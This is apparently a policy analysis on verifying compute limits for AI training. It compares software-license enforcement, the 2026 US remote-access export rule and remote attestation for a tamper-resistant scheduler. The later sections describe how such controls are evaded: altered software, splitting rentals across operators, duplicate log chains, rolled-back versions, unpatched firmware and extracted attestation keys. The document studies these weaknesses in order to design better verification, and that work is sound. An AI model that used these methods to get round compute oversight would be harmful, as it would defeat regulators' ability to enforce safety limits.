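Vendors differ in what they do when the heartbeat fails. Ansys, which makes engineering software, gives users of its Lumerical optics program 60 minutes to reconnect before they can no longer edit or save. A running simulation stops with an error after several failed attempts to reach the server. The server waits two to three hours for the missing heartbeat and then gives the license to someone else.

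The firm can also write an options file that divides the ten licenses among its teams, much as an administrator divides GPUs in Slurm. In the same file, the firm decides whether the server keeps a detailed usage log.

### The identifier, the clock and the program

The signature protects the license file well. The rest of the system depends on the machine's identifier, its clock and the licensed program, all of which the customer controls.

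Tying a license to a machine's identifier worked reasonably well when each license server ran on its own physical machine. It is less secure on virtual machines, because a customer can copy one along with the licenses inside it. FlexNet used to check a single identifier for licenses that it kept in encrypted storage on a virtual machine. By 2023 it checked up to three, and a change in any of them invalidated the licenses. Honest customers may change an identifier by accident when they move a virtual machine to another server, and then have to ask the vendor for a repair. Vendors can instead tie a license to a USB device or to a TPM, a security chip in the computer, though in the 2023 edition the TPM option worked only on Windows.

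A license with an expiry date relies on the computer's clock, which the customer's administrators can set. Vendors therefore look for signs that someone has changed the clock. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting*, for example, lists a clock set too far back among the reasons a machine may fail to get a license.

The program is the hardest of these to protect. A license server can count only the copies that request a license, and someone with full rights on a computer can alter a program so that it stops requesting one. Altered copies of commercial software have circulated for decades. The server would still count the unaltered copies correctly, just as Slurm keeps correct records of every job that goes through it.

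### IBM's meter on the customer's machines

IBM licenses much of its server software by processor core. Normally the customer needs licenses for every core in the server, which IBM calls full capacity. Under sub-capacity licensing, the customer needs them only for the cores available to the virtual machine that runs the software. If the virtual machine has eight cores on a 64-core server, the customer pays for eight.

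In return, the customer has to run a meter. IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Overview* requires the IBM License Metric Tool or another tool that IBM has approved. The customer's main duties are to:

- install the meter within 90 days of deploying the first eligible product, according to Redress Compliance, a firm that advises customers in licensing disputes
- analyse, reconcile and sign the reports at least once a quarter, according to IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Terms and Conditions*
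- keep the reports for two years
- give them to IBM or its auditors on request.

IBM says a customer that misses a report or sets up the meter incorrectly has to license the software at full capacity, which in the example means 64 cores instead of eight. Redress Compliance warns that each requirement applies separately, so a perfect installation does not make up for a missing quarterly report.

The meter records the highest capacity in the period, whether or not the software used it. If an administrator enlarges the virtual machine to twelve cores for one weekend, the customer needs twelve licenses. IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Compliance* adds that customers must have the licenses before they increase capacity and get no grace period to buy them afterwards. The meter does not stop customers from exceeding their licensed capacity, but it produces a record that IBM can use to charge them later.

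Customers that pay for the whole server have much lighter counting and reporting duties. SoftwareOne (2023), a reseller, quotes IBM terms that let them count their licenses by hand and report once a year. They have less to hide because how they divide the server doesn't affect the price.

A compute rule could offer operators the same choice. In 30 days, 20,000 H100s can perform at most about 10^26 FLOP, assuming every chip runs at its dense 8-bit peak throughout. An operator could accept this as its official total, in which case it would need to prove only how many chips it had, or it could supply evidence for a lower figure.

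This would make withholding records expensive. But a complete set of convincing false reports would not trigger IBM's full-capacity rule, so IBM would have to find the fraud in an audit.

### Software limits that Oracle does not accept

Oracle also licenses its database by processor, but it rejects many of the limits customers set for themselves. Oracle (2022) lists which partitioning methods (ways of dividing a server) can reduce the number of licenses a customer needs.

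| Category | Technologies listed | Can it reduce the number of licenses? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft partitioning | VMware, Oracle VM, AIX Workload Manager, Solaris 9 Resource Containers, HP Process Resource Manager, affinity management | No, apart from the exceptions below |
| Hard partitioning | Physical Domains, IBM's LPAR and Micro-Partitions, Solaris Zones, nPar, vPar, Integrity Virtual Machine, Secure Resource Partitions, Fujitsu's PPAR | Yes, if the partition has a maximum number of cores |
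| Trusted Partitions | Oracle VM Server or Oracle Linux KVM on approved Oracle machines | Yes, usually only with Oracle's monitoring software |

Oracle gives only brief reasons for treating soft and hard partitioning differently. It describes soft partitioning as flexible because administrators can fairly easily give a program more processors when it needs them. Hard partitioning splits one server into smaller ones, typically with their own processors, memory and operating systems. The implied objection is that a customer can lower a soft limit for an audit and raise it again afterwards, as an operator can with its own GPU quota.

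Oracle's distinction between hard and soft partitioning is partly commercial, however. Several technologies on the hard list are software. Oracle VM is on the soft list, but Oracle accepts its own Oracle VM Server as hard partitioning if the customer assigns specific cores to each virtual machine. The policy offers no such exception for VMware, a competitor. Oracle earns more when it does not recognize a limit, so the list is weak evidence of which limits are technically secure.

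When Oracle rejects a limit, it charges for wherever its software could run. A customer that copies a container image with Oracle software to a Kubernetes node must license all of that node's processors, whether or not it starts the container. If a customer uses IBM's feature to move running partitions between two servers, Oracle requires licenses for every core on both.

ServiceNow's *Oracle Database and WebLogic Server licensing in soft-partitioned environments* describes how the company's license-tracking product applies the rule to clusters that run Nutanix, another virtualization system. If a customer runs one database in an eight-core virtual machine on a cluster of ten 32-core servers, the product counts all 320 cores in the cluster rather than the virtual machine's eight.

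Oracle's Trusted Partitions are closer to what a verifier might want. Oracle accepts a software limit in this case because it supplied the machine and, in most cases, its own software monitors each virtual machine. The customer pays for the highest number of virtual processors it ran at any one time. A regulator could similarly accept an operator's quota only on approved hardware with approved monitoring, although the operator would still physically control both.

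### GPUs that slow down without a license

NVIDIA goes further than IBM and Oracle by making the GPU less useful to customers without a license. Its vGPU software provides GPUs to virtual machines, mostly for remote desktops and workstations, and each virtual machine checks out a license when it starts. NVIDIA explains that customers can use its license server or host one in their own data center.

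NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes what happens if a virtual machine cannot get a license. The GPU works at full capability for the first 20 minutes after the virtual machine starts. The software then limits graphics to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, it limits graphics to three frames per second and CUDA stops working. If the virtual machine later gets a license, the GPU returns to full capability, though users may have to restart their programs.

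By default, a licensed virtual machine can keep working for a day without contacting the license server. On Windows, an administrator can set this period anywhere from ten minutes to seven days on the virtual machine itself, so the customer chooses its own grace period within NVIDIA's limits.

Even here, NVIDIA relies on contracts for part of the enforcement. For one type of virtual GPU, every simultaneous user needs a license, but the software checks for only one license. Other uses have no software check. In those cases, NVIDIA's status command shows the product as licensed by default, even though nobody has checked out a license. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from these status reports whether a license had been checked out.

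### Failing closed and the length of a grace period

A control fails closed if work stops when the control cannot operate, and fails open if work continues. Ansys's and NVIDIA's license controls both fail closed after a delay. IBM's meter fails open because the software runs without it, though the customer then owes more money.

Failing closed makes a limit stricter, but it also means that network faults can cause lost work. FlexNet customers can reduce this risk by running three license servers, at least two of which must be in contact. By default, a server that receives no messages from the others for 79 seconds shuts down its vendor daemon, so a fault that isolates all three servers from one another stops all new license check-outs.

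FlexSim, which makes simulation software, accepts the inconvenience of letting FlexNet close its program after a lost connection. A FlexSim developer explained on a user forum that if the company handled the fault itself, customers might be able to run more copies than they had bought.

Stopping a training cluster would cost far more than closing a desktop program. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a license server outage that idled 100,000 GPUs would waste $200,000 an hour. Whoever controlled the server could also halt a developer's work for political or commercial reasons. Developers would probably insist on backup servers and a grace period.

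During a grace period, the limit has no effect. The table applies four intervals from software licensing to a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| Interval | Length | FLOP the cluster could perform |
|---|---|---|
| Ansys's time to reconnect before editing stops | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| NVIDIA's default time without contact | 1 day | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| FlexNet's default loan of a license to a disconnected computer | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 |
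| IBM's longest time between signed reports | about 91 days | 3.1 × 10^26 |

If a regulator allowed a run to exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 1%, the grace period on this cluster could last at most about seven hours. On a cluster one-tenth the size, it could last almost three days. A single grace period for every operator would therefore be too long for the largest clusters or needlessly short for smaller ones.

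### Audits, penalties and honest mistakes

IBM's right to audit is useful because the customer cannot know which records IBM will ask for, or when. The customer must keep reports for two years, so an auditor can request old reports as well as recent ones. To catch false reports, the auditor would also need outside evidence, such as purchase records or an independent count of the servers.

Under the full-capacity rule, IBM also does not have to prove exactly how much a customer used. A compute regulator could similarly assume that an operator with missing records ran every chip at full speed for the whole period, but only if the regulator already had a reliable count of the chips.

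Penalties have to exceed the price of compliance. If a customer caught using eight unlicensed cores had to buy only eight licenses, it would lose almost nothing by waiting. If IBM charged the customer for all 64 cores, hiding the eight would lose the customer money on average whenever the chance of detection was above one in eight.

The same rule can be harsh on customers that make mistakes. *IBM Approves Limited Exceptions to ILMT Sub-Capacity Reporting* reports that many customers found it difficult or impossible to get the meter installed and working, and had little help. IBM maintained that they still owed the full-capacity price.

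License servers also make errors, and the known errors often overcount users. Revenera's *additional license consumed on client reconnection post heartbeat interval* describes a program that loses its connection, reconnects and takes a second license, while the first may stay in use indefinitely. NVIDIA (2025) warns that a virtual machine that does not shut down properly can hold its license for seven days, so a customer that often creates and destroys virtual machines may run out of licenses.

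Deliberate evasion usually has the opposite effect, because the evader wants a low count and tidy records. An honest customer with an unreliable network may therefore have a worse-looking log than a careful cheat. A regulator that automatically fined every discrepancy would mostly punish bad administration. It could instead require prompt correction, apply the full-capacity assumption in the meantime, and keep its heaviest penalties for cases with evidence of intent, such as altered software.

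Public data on license audits show little about how common each problem is. In the Oracle cases that Redress Compliance handled in 2024 and 2025, Oracle billed for a median of 3.5 times as many cores as were running databases, and only machine-generated records reduced that number. The firm earns money from such disputes, and its clients are not a random sample of Oracle's customers. The gap also reflects Oracle's partitioning policy, its rule about where software could run. Redress Compliance notes that this policy has never been part of Oracle's master agreement, and Oracle's own document states that it is not a contract. A customer may therefore owe 3.5 times as much by Oracle's count without having hidden anything or broken a term it signed.

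The dispute suggests that a compute rule should define its unit before anyone starts counting. Otherwise, an operator and a regulator could agree on every entry in a job history and still disagree about whether idle GPUs, failed runs or 8-bit operations count toward the limit.

### Losses that a vendor can accept

Vendors do not need perfect enforcement, because payment largely makes up for the loss from overuse. With FlexNet's overdraft feature, a vendor can let a customer temporarily use more licenses than it bought and report the excess. The vendor would rather send a larger bill than interrupt a paying customer's work.

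However, an overdraft would defeat the purpose of a limit meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, because paying for the extra compute afterward would not undo the training run.

Vendors can also spread their losses over many customers. If 2% of a vendor's 10,000 equal-sized customers pay nothing, it loses 2% of its revenue and can raise prices slightly to compensate. But if 20 developers can train a dangerous model and each independently has a 2% chance of secretly doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. A compliance rate that would satisfy a software company could be far too low for a safety limit.

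The comparison also makes vendors' technical controls look more effective than they are, because customers have other reasons to comply. A company that uses an altered program may lose access to updates and technical support, and usually wants to keep doing business with the vendor. An AI developer does not depend on a regulator for its scheduler or its models. A regulator has other powers, such as compulsory inspections and criminal penalties, though these may have little effect on a state-backed operator.

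Reporting rules, such as those in Executive Order 14110, are much closer to software licensing. A report on a training run that arrived three months late would still have given the government most of the information it wanted, and a fine for lateness could have encouraged others to report on time. IBM's combination of a meter, retained records, audits and an expensive default could work reasonably well for such rules when companies mean to comply.

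## Legal thresholds that rely on the operator's own count

Since 19 November 2026, an overseas data center has needed a US license to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of AI computing capacity. The operator determines for itself whether it has crossed that threshold, much as IBM's customers count their own processor cores.

### How a rental became an export question

For years, US export law did not restrict this kind of rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the position to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The bureau confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally buy H100s could therefore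 rent them in another country.

The new rule, section 744.24 of the regulations, covers the export and transfer of chips instead of their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips with "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The bureau reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak chip speed.

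The rule can apply even to an operator that has exported nothing because it bought its chips from a local dealer or has owned them for years. US export regulations count a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer, even if the item never moves. If a data center with only European customers leases 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license, regardless of who imported the chips.

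Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos to show social media users next.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

The export regulations define TPP by a formula:

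TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Specification sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. So a chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, excluding speedups from sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. If the result differs between number formats, the highest one counts.

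An H100 performs 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. TPP avoids the ambiguity in Executive Order 14110's capacity threshold.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Whole eight-GPU servers |
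|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance's subsidiary leases from Nscale in Norway come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, used the same unit to count purchases. The government never enforced it and has now rescinded it. The rule let exporters send a buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under a simplified procedure, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. That is equivalent to 1,699 H100s. The allowance covered purchases from all exporters together, so no single seller could calculate the total, and the buyer had to provide a certificate before shipment. The November rule, by contrast, counts capacity in use, which can change every hour.

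### Turning the threshold into a quota

Suppose an operator has 4,000 H100s in one data center and four Chinese-owned tenants. In Slurm, it could put their accounts under one parent account with a group limit of 757 GPUs. If it rents out whole servers, it could assign the four tenants a separate partition of 94 servers. An operator with several types of chip could use Kueue to count each H100 as 15,832 credits and each B200 as 36,000, with a quota of 12,000,000 credits. Tenants holding 400 H100s could then hold at most 157 B200s at the same time.

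The operator first has to decide whether the threshold applies to each tenant separately or to all of them together. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. If each tenant has 300 H100s, none is above the threshold alone, but together they hold 19 million TPP. A cautious operator would count them together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments on the rule, which are due by 19 January 2027.

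The operator must also count capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Slurm limit of 757 H100s at each of two linked sites would permit twice the legal amount. The operator would have to split the 757 between the sites, for example as 400 and 357, or serve these tenants from only one of them.

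To show that it stayed within the threshold, an operator would need several records:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Inventory of chips by model and site | The TPP of each group of servers |
| Ownership file for each customer | Which customers the rule covers |
| History of GPU allocations | The most TPP those customers held at any one time |
| Log of quota changes | Whether anyone raised the cap, and when |
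| Map of network links between sites | Which sites to count together |

The allocation history has to show the peak. A tenant that held 1,200 H100s for half of March and none for the other half averaged 600, which is within the threshold, but peaked at 19 million TPP, which is well above it. A monthly bill that lists only total GPU-hours would not show that peak.

Cloud companies were warned about most of this paperwork. When the House passed a remote access bill in January 2026, Wise (2026) told them in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* to expect more customer checks and more documentation of each transaction. The operator produces every record in the table. An outsider could compare the chip inventory with the seller's invoices, but the invoices would not show who used the chips.

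### No limit on total use

The threshold restricts capacity but not total FLOP. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at peak, less than a hundredth of the executive order's capacity threshold. The table shows how long a customer just within the limit would take to reach various training thresholds at 40% utilisation.

| Training compute | Where the threshold comes from | Time at 12,000,000 TPP |
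|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Revoked US threshold for biological models | 4 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Nearly 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | More than 10 years |

Using 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve each of these times. The rule could therefore seriously slow a frontier training run at one site, but it would barely delay a small model trained on biological data. The 90-day provision leaves a larger temporary gap, because a cluster of 2,304 B200s could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

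A customer could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator would correctly report less than 12 million TPP, while the customer would control almost 119 million. If the customer combined the sites using training methods that exchange little data, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13 months, or somewhat longer because splitting the run loses some efficiency. The customer's software might make the ten sites "linked", but an operator could not easily find out about the other nine.

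The exemption for recommender systems means the threshold also depends on the type of work. A social media company with 2,000 H100s might use them all for recommendations one month and half of them for a language model the next. The scheduler would show the same number of GPUs in both months. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would not distinguish the two uses either, because companies train both recommender systems and language models. Unless the operator can inspect the jobs, it has to rely on the customer's description.

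### Knowledge and penalties

A company needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness that the use is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness when someone consciously disregards or deliberately avoids the facts.

Suppose a dealer sells 2,000 H100s to a data center that promises in writing not to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. If the promise is false and the dealer had no reason to doubt it, the data center has violated the rule but the dealer probably has not. If the dealer knew that the data center's only large customer was Chinese, the written promise would not protect it. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects sellers and data centers to check for direct and indirect ownership, so a company can't safely avoid the rule by not asking about it.

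An operator can hardly claim not to know how many GPUs its own scheduler has allocated, though it could more plausibly say it didn't know who was behind a reseller. The rule covers indirect access, but prosecutors would still have to show that the operator knew, or avoided learning, where the computing power went.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is either a fixed sum (roughly $370,000 in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If officials valued 2,000 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, that maximum would be $120 million. An operator that expected to earn $30 million from an illegal lease would lose money on average only if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount were above 25%.

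Fines are also hard to collect from a foreign company with no assets in the United States. The bureau can instead place such a company on the Entity List, which means exporters need a license to ship US technology to it. This is a serious threat to a provider that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive, but it would matter less to an operator that already had all the chips it needed for one training run. The bureau also threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

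The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided computing power to Chinese companies, shows how long enforcement can take. US officials suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports the government's account of the case. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents and Singapore police made on-site checks. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Investigators used the seller's records and site visits, so they did not depend entirely on what the operator reported.

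### Outside checks in two other US measures

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for NVIDIA's H200, its equivalents and slower chips. The chips must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that there is enough supply for US customers. Sales to China cannot exceed half the volume sold in the United States, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips' performance.

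The laboratory test is an outside check, which the November rule's count of capacity lacks. A chip's peak speed is also easier to check than a customer's capacity. The speed stays the same after the chip leaves the laboratory, so one test before shipment is useful for years, while a data center can change the capacity it provides to one customer with a single command. The buyer's screening of its customers has the same weakness as the November rule, because the company that does the checking has a commercial interest in the result.

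Regular outside audits could address part of this weakness. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies including Google and NVIDIA agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could check whether staff identify each customer's parent company and whether anyone can raise a quota without approval. Such an audit would still offer only weak protection against executives who override the controls, and the six companies do not include specialist overseas providers such as Nscale.

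### Costs, objections and replies

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. This figure is hard to interpret as a cost because the rule was meant to prevent some of these deals. A better measure of unintended harm would be the number of permitted deals that companies abandoned because they were unsure how to count or whom to identify.

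Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements significant but contestable. Operators relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed contracts, and some now have 90 days to obtain a license for business they had understood to be legal.

Another objection, raised in American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, is that earlier bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, would probably slow AI development in the United States as well as abroad. The think tank later set out the case for restrictions in *Beyond Chips*, which describes access to compute as a key determinant of AI progress and credits export controls with preserving a US advantage over adversaries.

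Supporters reply that a ban on selling chips makes little sense if the same customer can rent them. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance, though it warns that controlling that access would require more identity checks.

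Shortly before the rule, NVIDIA reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* includes one response that this would "definitely hurt business". Revenue is a poor substitute for TPP. A provider with $1 billion in annual revenue could earn $490 million from Chinese customers and still comply. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for about 28,000 GPUs running all year. Yet a small provider whose only customer was a Chinese company renting 50 GPUs would not comply.

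SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and running them overseas. Its data indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have already reached China. If training moves there, the rule will have made it more expensive, but US officials will lose the chance to demand records from the overseas operators that would have hosted it.

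## Proving to an outsider which control software is running

A regulator that did not want to rely on an operator's own count of its compute use could ask for proof of which software does the counting. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded, can provide part of that proof. Cloud customers already use it to check rented servers before sending them secrets. An operator could use it to show a verifier that its scheduler enforces an agreed limit.

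### From power-on to a signed statement

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware loads a boot program, the boot program loads the operating system, and the operating system starts the scheduler. In a measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage's code before running it, and adds the hash to a register in a protected chip. Software cannot simply overwrite the register, because the chip mixes each new hash with the value already there:

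new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

If someone alters the scheduler to ignore its cap, the register reflects the altered code before that code runs. The altered program can add more hashes, but it cannot work out which ones would restore the expected value.

The verifier then checks the machine from a distance:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
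2. The protected hardware signs the register values and the nonce with a private key that ordinary software cannot read.
3. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates that link the key to its maker.
4. It compares the register values with those of a build it has approved.

The nonce stops the operator from sending a statement it recorded before changing the software. The verifier can work out the expected values without the operator's help only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file.

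No earlier stage measures the first code that runs. The verifier has to trust whoever made that code and the hardware that holds the signing key.

### Attesting a scheduler on AWS

Suppose a startup runs Slurm on EC2 servers and has agreed with a regulator to cap every job at 64 GPUs. The startup administers the cluster, so the regulator would normally have to trust it to enforce the cap. In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for EC2 instances, including those with GPUs (AWS, 2025). Before then, customers could lock their own administrators out of an instance but could not verify that a particular instance was configured that way.

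The startup builds a machine image, the file its head node boots from. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the build process computes a hash of the entire image, including the applications and the boot process. The regulator builds the same image from source and records the expected hash values. The startup then launches the head node and requests an attestation document from NitroTPM, Nitro's version of the TPM security chip.

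AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists what the document contains, including the time, the register values and the certificates. The nonce is optional, so the regulator has to require one. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains which registers matter. Register 4 identifies the boot program, which contains hashes that prevent it from loading any code that doesn't match them. Register 12 covers the boot program's command line. Registers 0 and 1 generally cover the earliest boot code, which AWS controls, but they always hold constant values so that AWS can update that code. The regulator can therefore check the startup's software in detail but can't use registers 0 and 1 to check AWS's.

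AWS also holds the signing keys. The Nitro Hypervisor signs each document, and the certificates chain to a root certificate whose private key is in AWS's own certificate service. This works well for a limit on the startup, because AWS is a third party with little reason to lie for a small customer. If the limit applied to Amazon's own AI models, Amazon would be vouching for its own compliance.

The registers record the machine's state at boot. If an administrator logged in and raised the cap from 64 to 640 GPUs, the register values would stay the same until the next restart. To make the statement useful, the startup would have to build the cap into the image and remove every way of logging in or changing the cap remotely.

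The startup could also keep its usage ledger in a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment that protects data even from the startup's own staff. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes six measurements for an enclave, including hashes of its application and of the parent instance's ID. If someone starts the enclave in debug mode, all the measurements are zero, so the verifier can reject them. AWS's key service can release a decryption key only to an enclave whose measurements match a policy. If the startup changed the ledger software, it would lose access to the key.

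GPUs can attest too. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, every H100 has a unique private key burned into it during production, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. NVIDIA runs a service that compares evidence from the GPU and the server's main processor with reference values. This check usually happens once, when the workload starts. It can show that the chip is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware, but not how many operations the chip performs afterwards.

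### A scheduler the operator could not quietly change

A verifier could combine these techniques into an attested scheduler, which would enforce rules that the operator could not change alone. Nobody sells a complete system like this, but many of the pieces exist.

| Part | What exists today | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public, reproducible build | Open-source schedulers and tools for attesting a machine image | A scheduler small enough to audit, with no administrator login |
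| Rules that change only with the verifier's signature | Digital signatures, and keys released only after attestation | A scheduler that refuses any unsigned change to a quota |
| Append-only log | Public logs of website certificates and of Apple's server software | A log of jobs and rule changes, with copies outside the operator's control |
| GPUs that accept work only from this scheduler | GPUs that attest to their own firmware | Chips that refuse to compute without a permit |

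A 64-GPU job might run as follows:

1. When the scheduler starts, it attests to a key service that the verifier controls. The service releases a signing key only to the approved build.
2. A researcher submits the job, and the scheduler checks it against a rule file signed by the verifier.
3. The scheduler records the job in the log and sends the newest log entry to the verifier.
4. The scheduler signs a permit that names the 64 GPUs and expires in an hour.
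5. Each GPU checks the permit and starts work. The scheduler renews the permit every hour while the job stays within the rules.

The operator would need the verifier's signature on a new rule file to raise the cap. If the operator altered the scheduler to skip that check, the altered build would not receive the signing key. An engineer with root access could still start a program directly on a node, but the GPUs would not run it without a permit. Locked GPUs would therefore meet the "always invoked" requirement of the reference-monitor test, as long as nobody could break the lock.

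Everything else in the design depends on these GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea offline licensing and lists strong protection against tampering among the open problems. Ansari compares three ways to build on-chip metering, a related mechanism. The first puts about 10,000 small circuits on the chip, each of which blocks essential functions until it has verified a license. They would take up at most about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, but they would be exposed to attackers across the chip's surface. The second puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the rest of the server. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure and may slow the chip down. The third and cheapest adapts the performance counters that H100s already have. Ansari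 considers it the weakest against a hostile owner because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research and cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. GPUs sold in the meantime would work without a permit.

Existing cluster software offers a weaker substitute. NIST's *Policy Based Governance in Trusted Container Platform* describes a system that runs workloads and decrypts program images only on attested machines. This protects sensitive jobs from untrusted servers, but a compute limit requires servers that refuse unapproved jobs. Intel states that its version for Kubernetes covers only pods that go through the Kubernetes scheduler. A user can bypass it by manually assigning a pod to a node.

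The log needs more than a chain of hashes, because an operator could keep two valid chains and show one to a regulator and the other to an auditor. Apple forbids this in its rules for public logs of website certificates. Verifiers of a compute log could detect a second chain by regularly comparing the newest entries they have received.

### Bad rules, old versions and missing machines

Attestation identifies the code, but someone still has to check that the code enforces the right rule. A verifier could approve a reproducible build of Slurm but overlook that its usage counter decays by default, which can keep a cap from ever taking effect. Every signature would still be valid, so the verifier would have to test the rule file for errors like this one before signing it.

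Old versions are a problem because a flawed scheduler can still produce a genuine statement with a fresh nonce. If the verifier approved version 1 in March and replaced it in June because of a bug, the operator could restart version 1 in July. The verifier would catch this if it had removed version 1's hash from its approved list. It might miss it if it accepted anything signed with a certain certificate, a convenient approach because the policy doesn't have to change with every update. AWS warns that old images then continue to pass until the customer issues a new certificate and updates the policy and the images.

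Operators may also have to update the firmware beneath the scheduler. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes flaws disclosed in August 2026 in the firmware for Intel TDX, a technology that isolates virtual machines from the server's operator. The flaws could have let someone who controlled the host bypass attestation checks. Google had already updated its servers. An operator that wanted to cheat would have a reason to keep the flawed firmware, so a verifier would need to reject the old version after a deadline. A very short deadline could halt honest operators that had not finished testing the update.

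Attestation can show that a declared machine runs the right software, but finding undeclared machines takes other methods, because machines outside the scheme send no statements. If a facility has 20,000 H100s and connects 12,000 of them to the attested scheduler, the verifier receives valid evidence about those 12,000 and none about the other 8,000.

### When the adversary owns the building

Even if the code has no flaws, someone has to vouch for the hardware. That root of trust is AWS for Nitro, NVIDIA for the H100 and Intel for TDX. Google also designs security chips for its own data centers, so a limit on Google or Amazon could depend on that company's own signature. A treaty partner might also distrust a foreign chip maker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that a government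 could secretly order a manufacturer to disclose its signing keys. The essay calls this speculation, but a rival state would probably take the possibility seriously.

The essay separates attestation from custody, meaning control of the physical machine. A valid attestation can show which software a processor loaded without showing who has access to the room. This matters because researchers announced in October 2025 that they had extracted attestation keys from current server processors they had physical access to. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that these designs rely on the operator for physical security, although many customers use them to avoid trusting the operator. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

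Anyone with an extracted key can sign a statement about software that never ran. The verifier would see a valid signature, its own nonce and the expected register values.

AMD and Intel replied that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their products' protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for this reason. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position.

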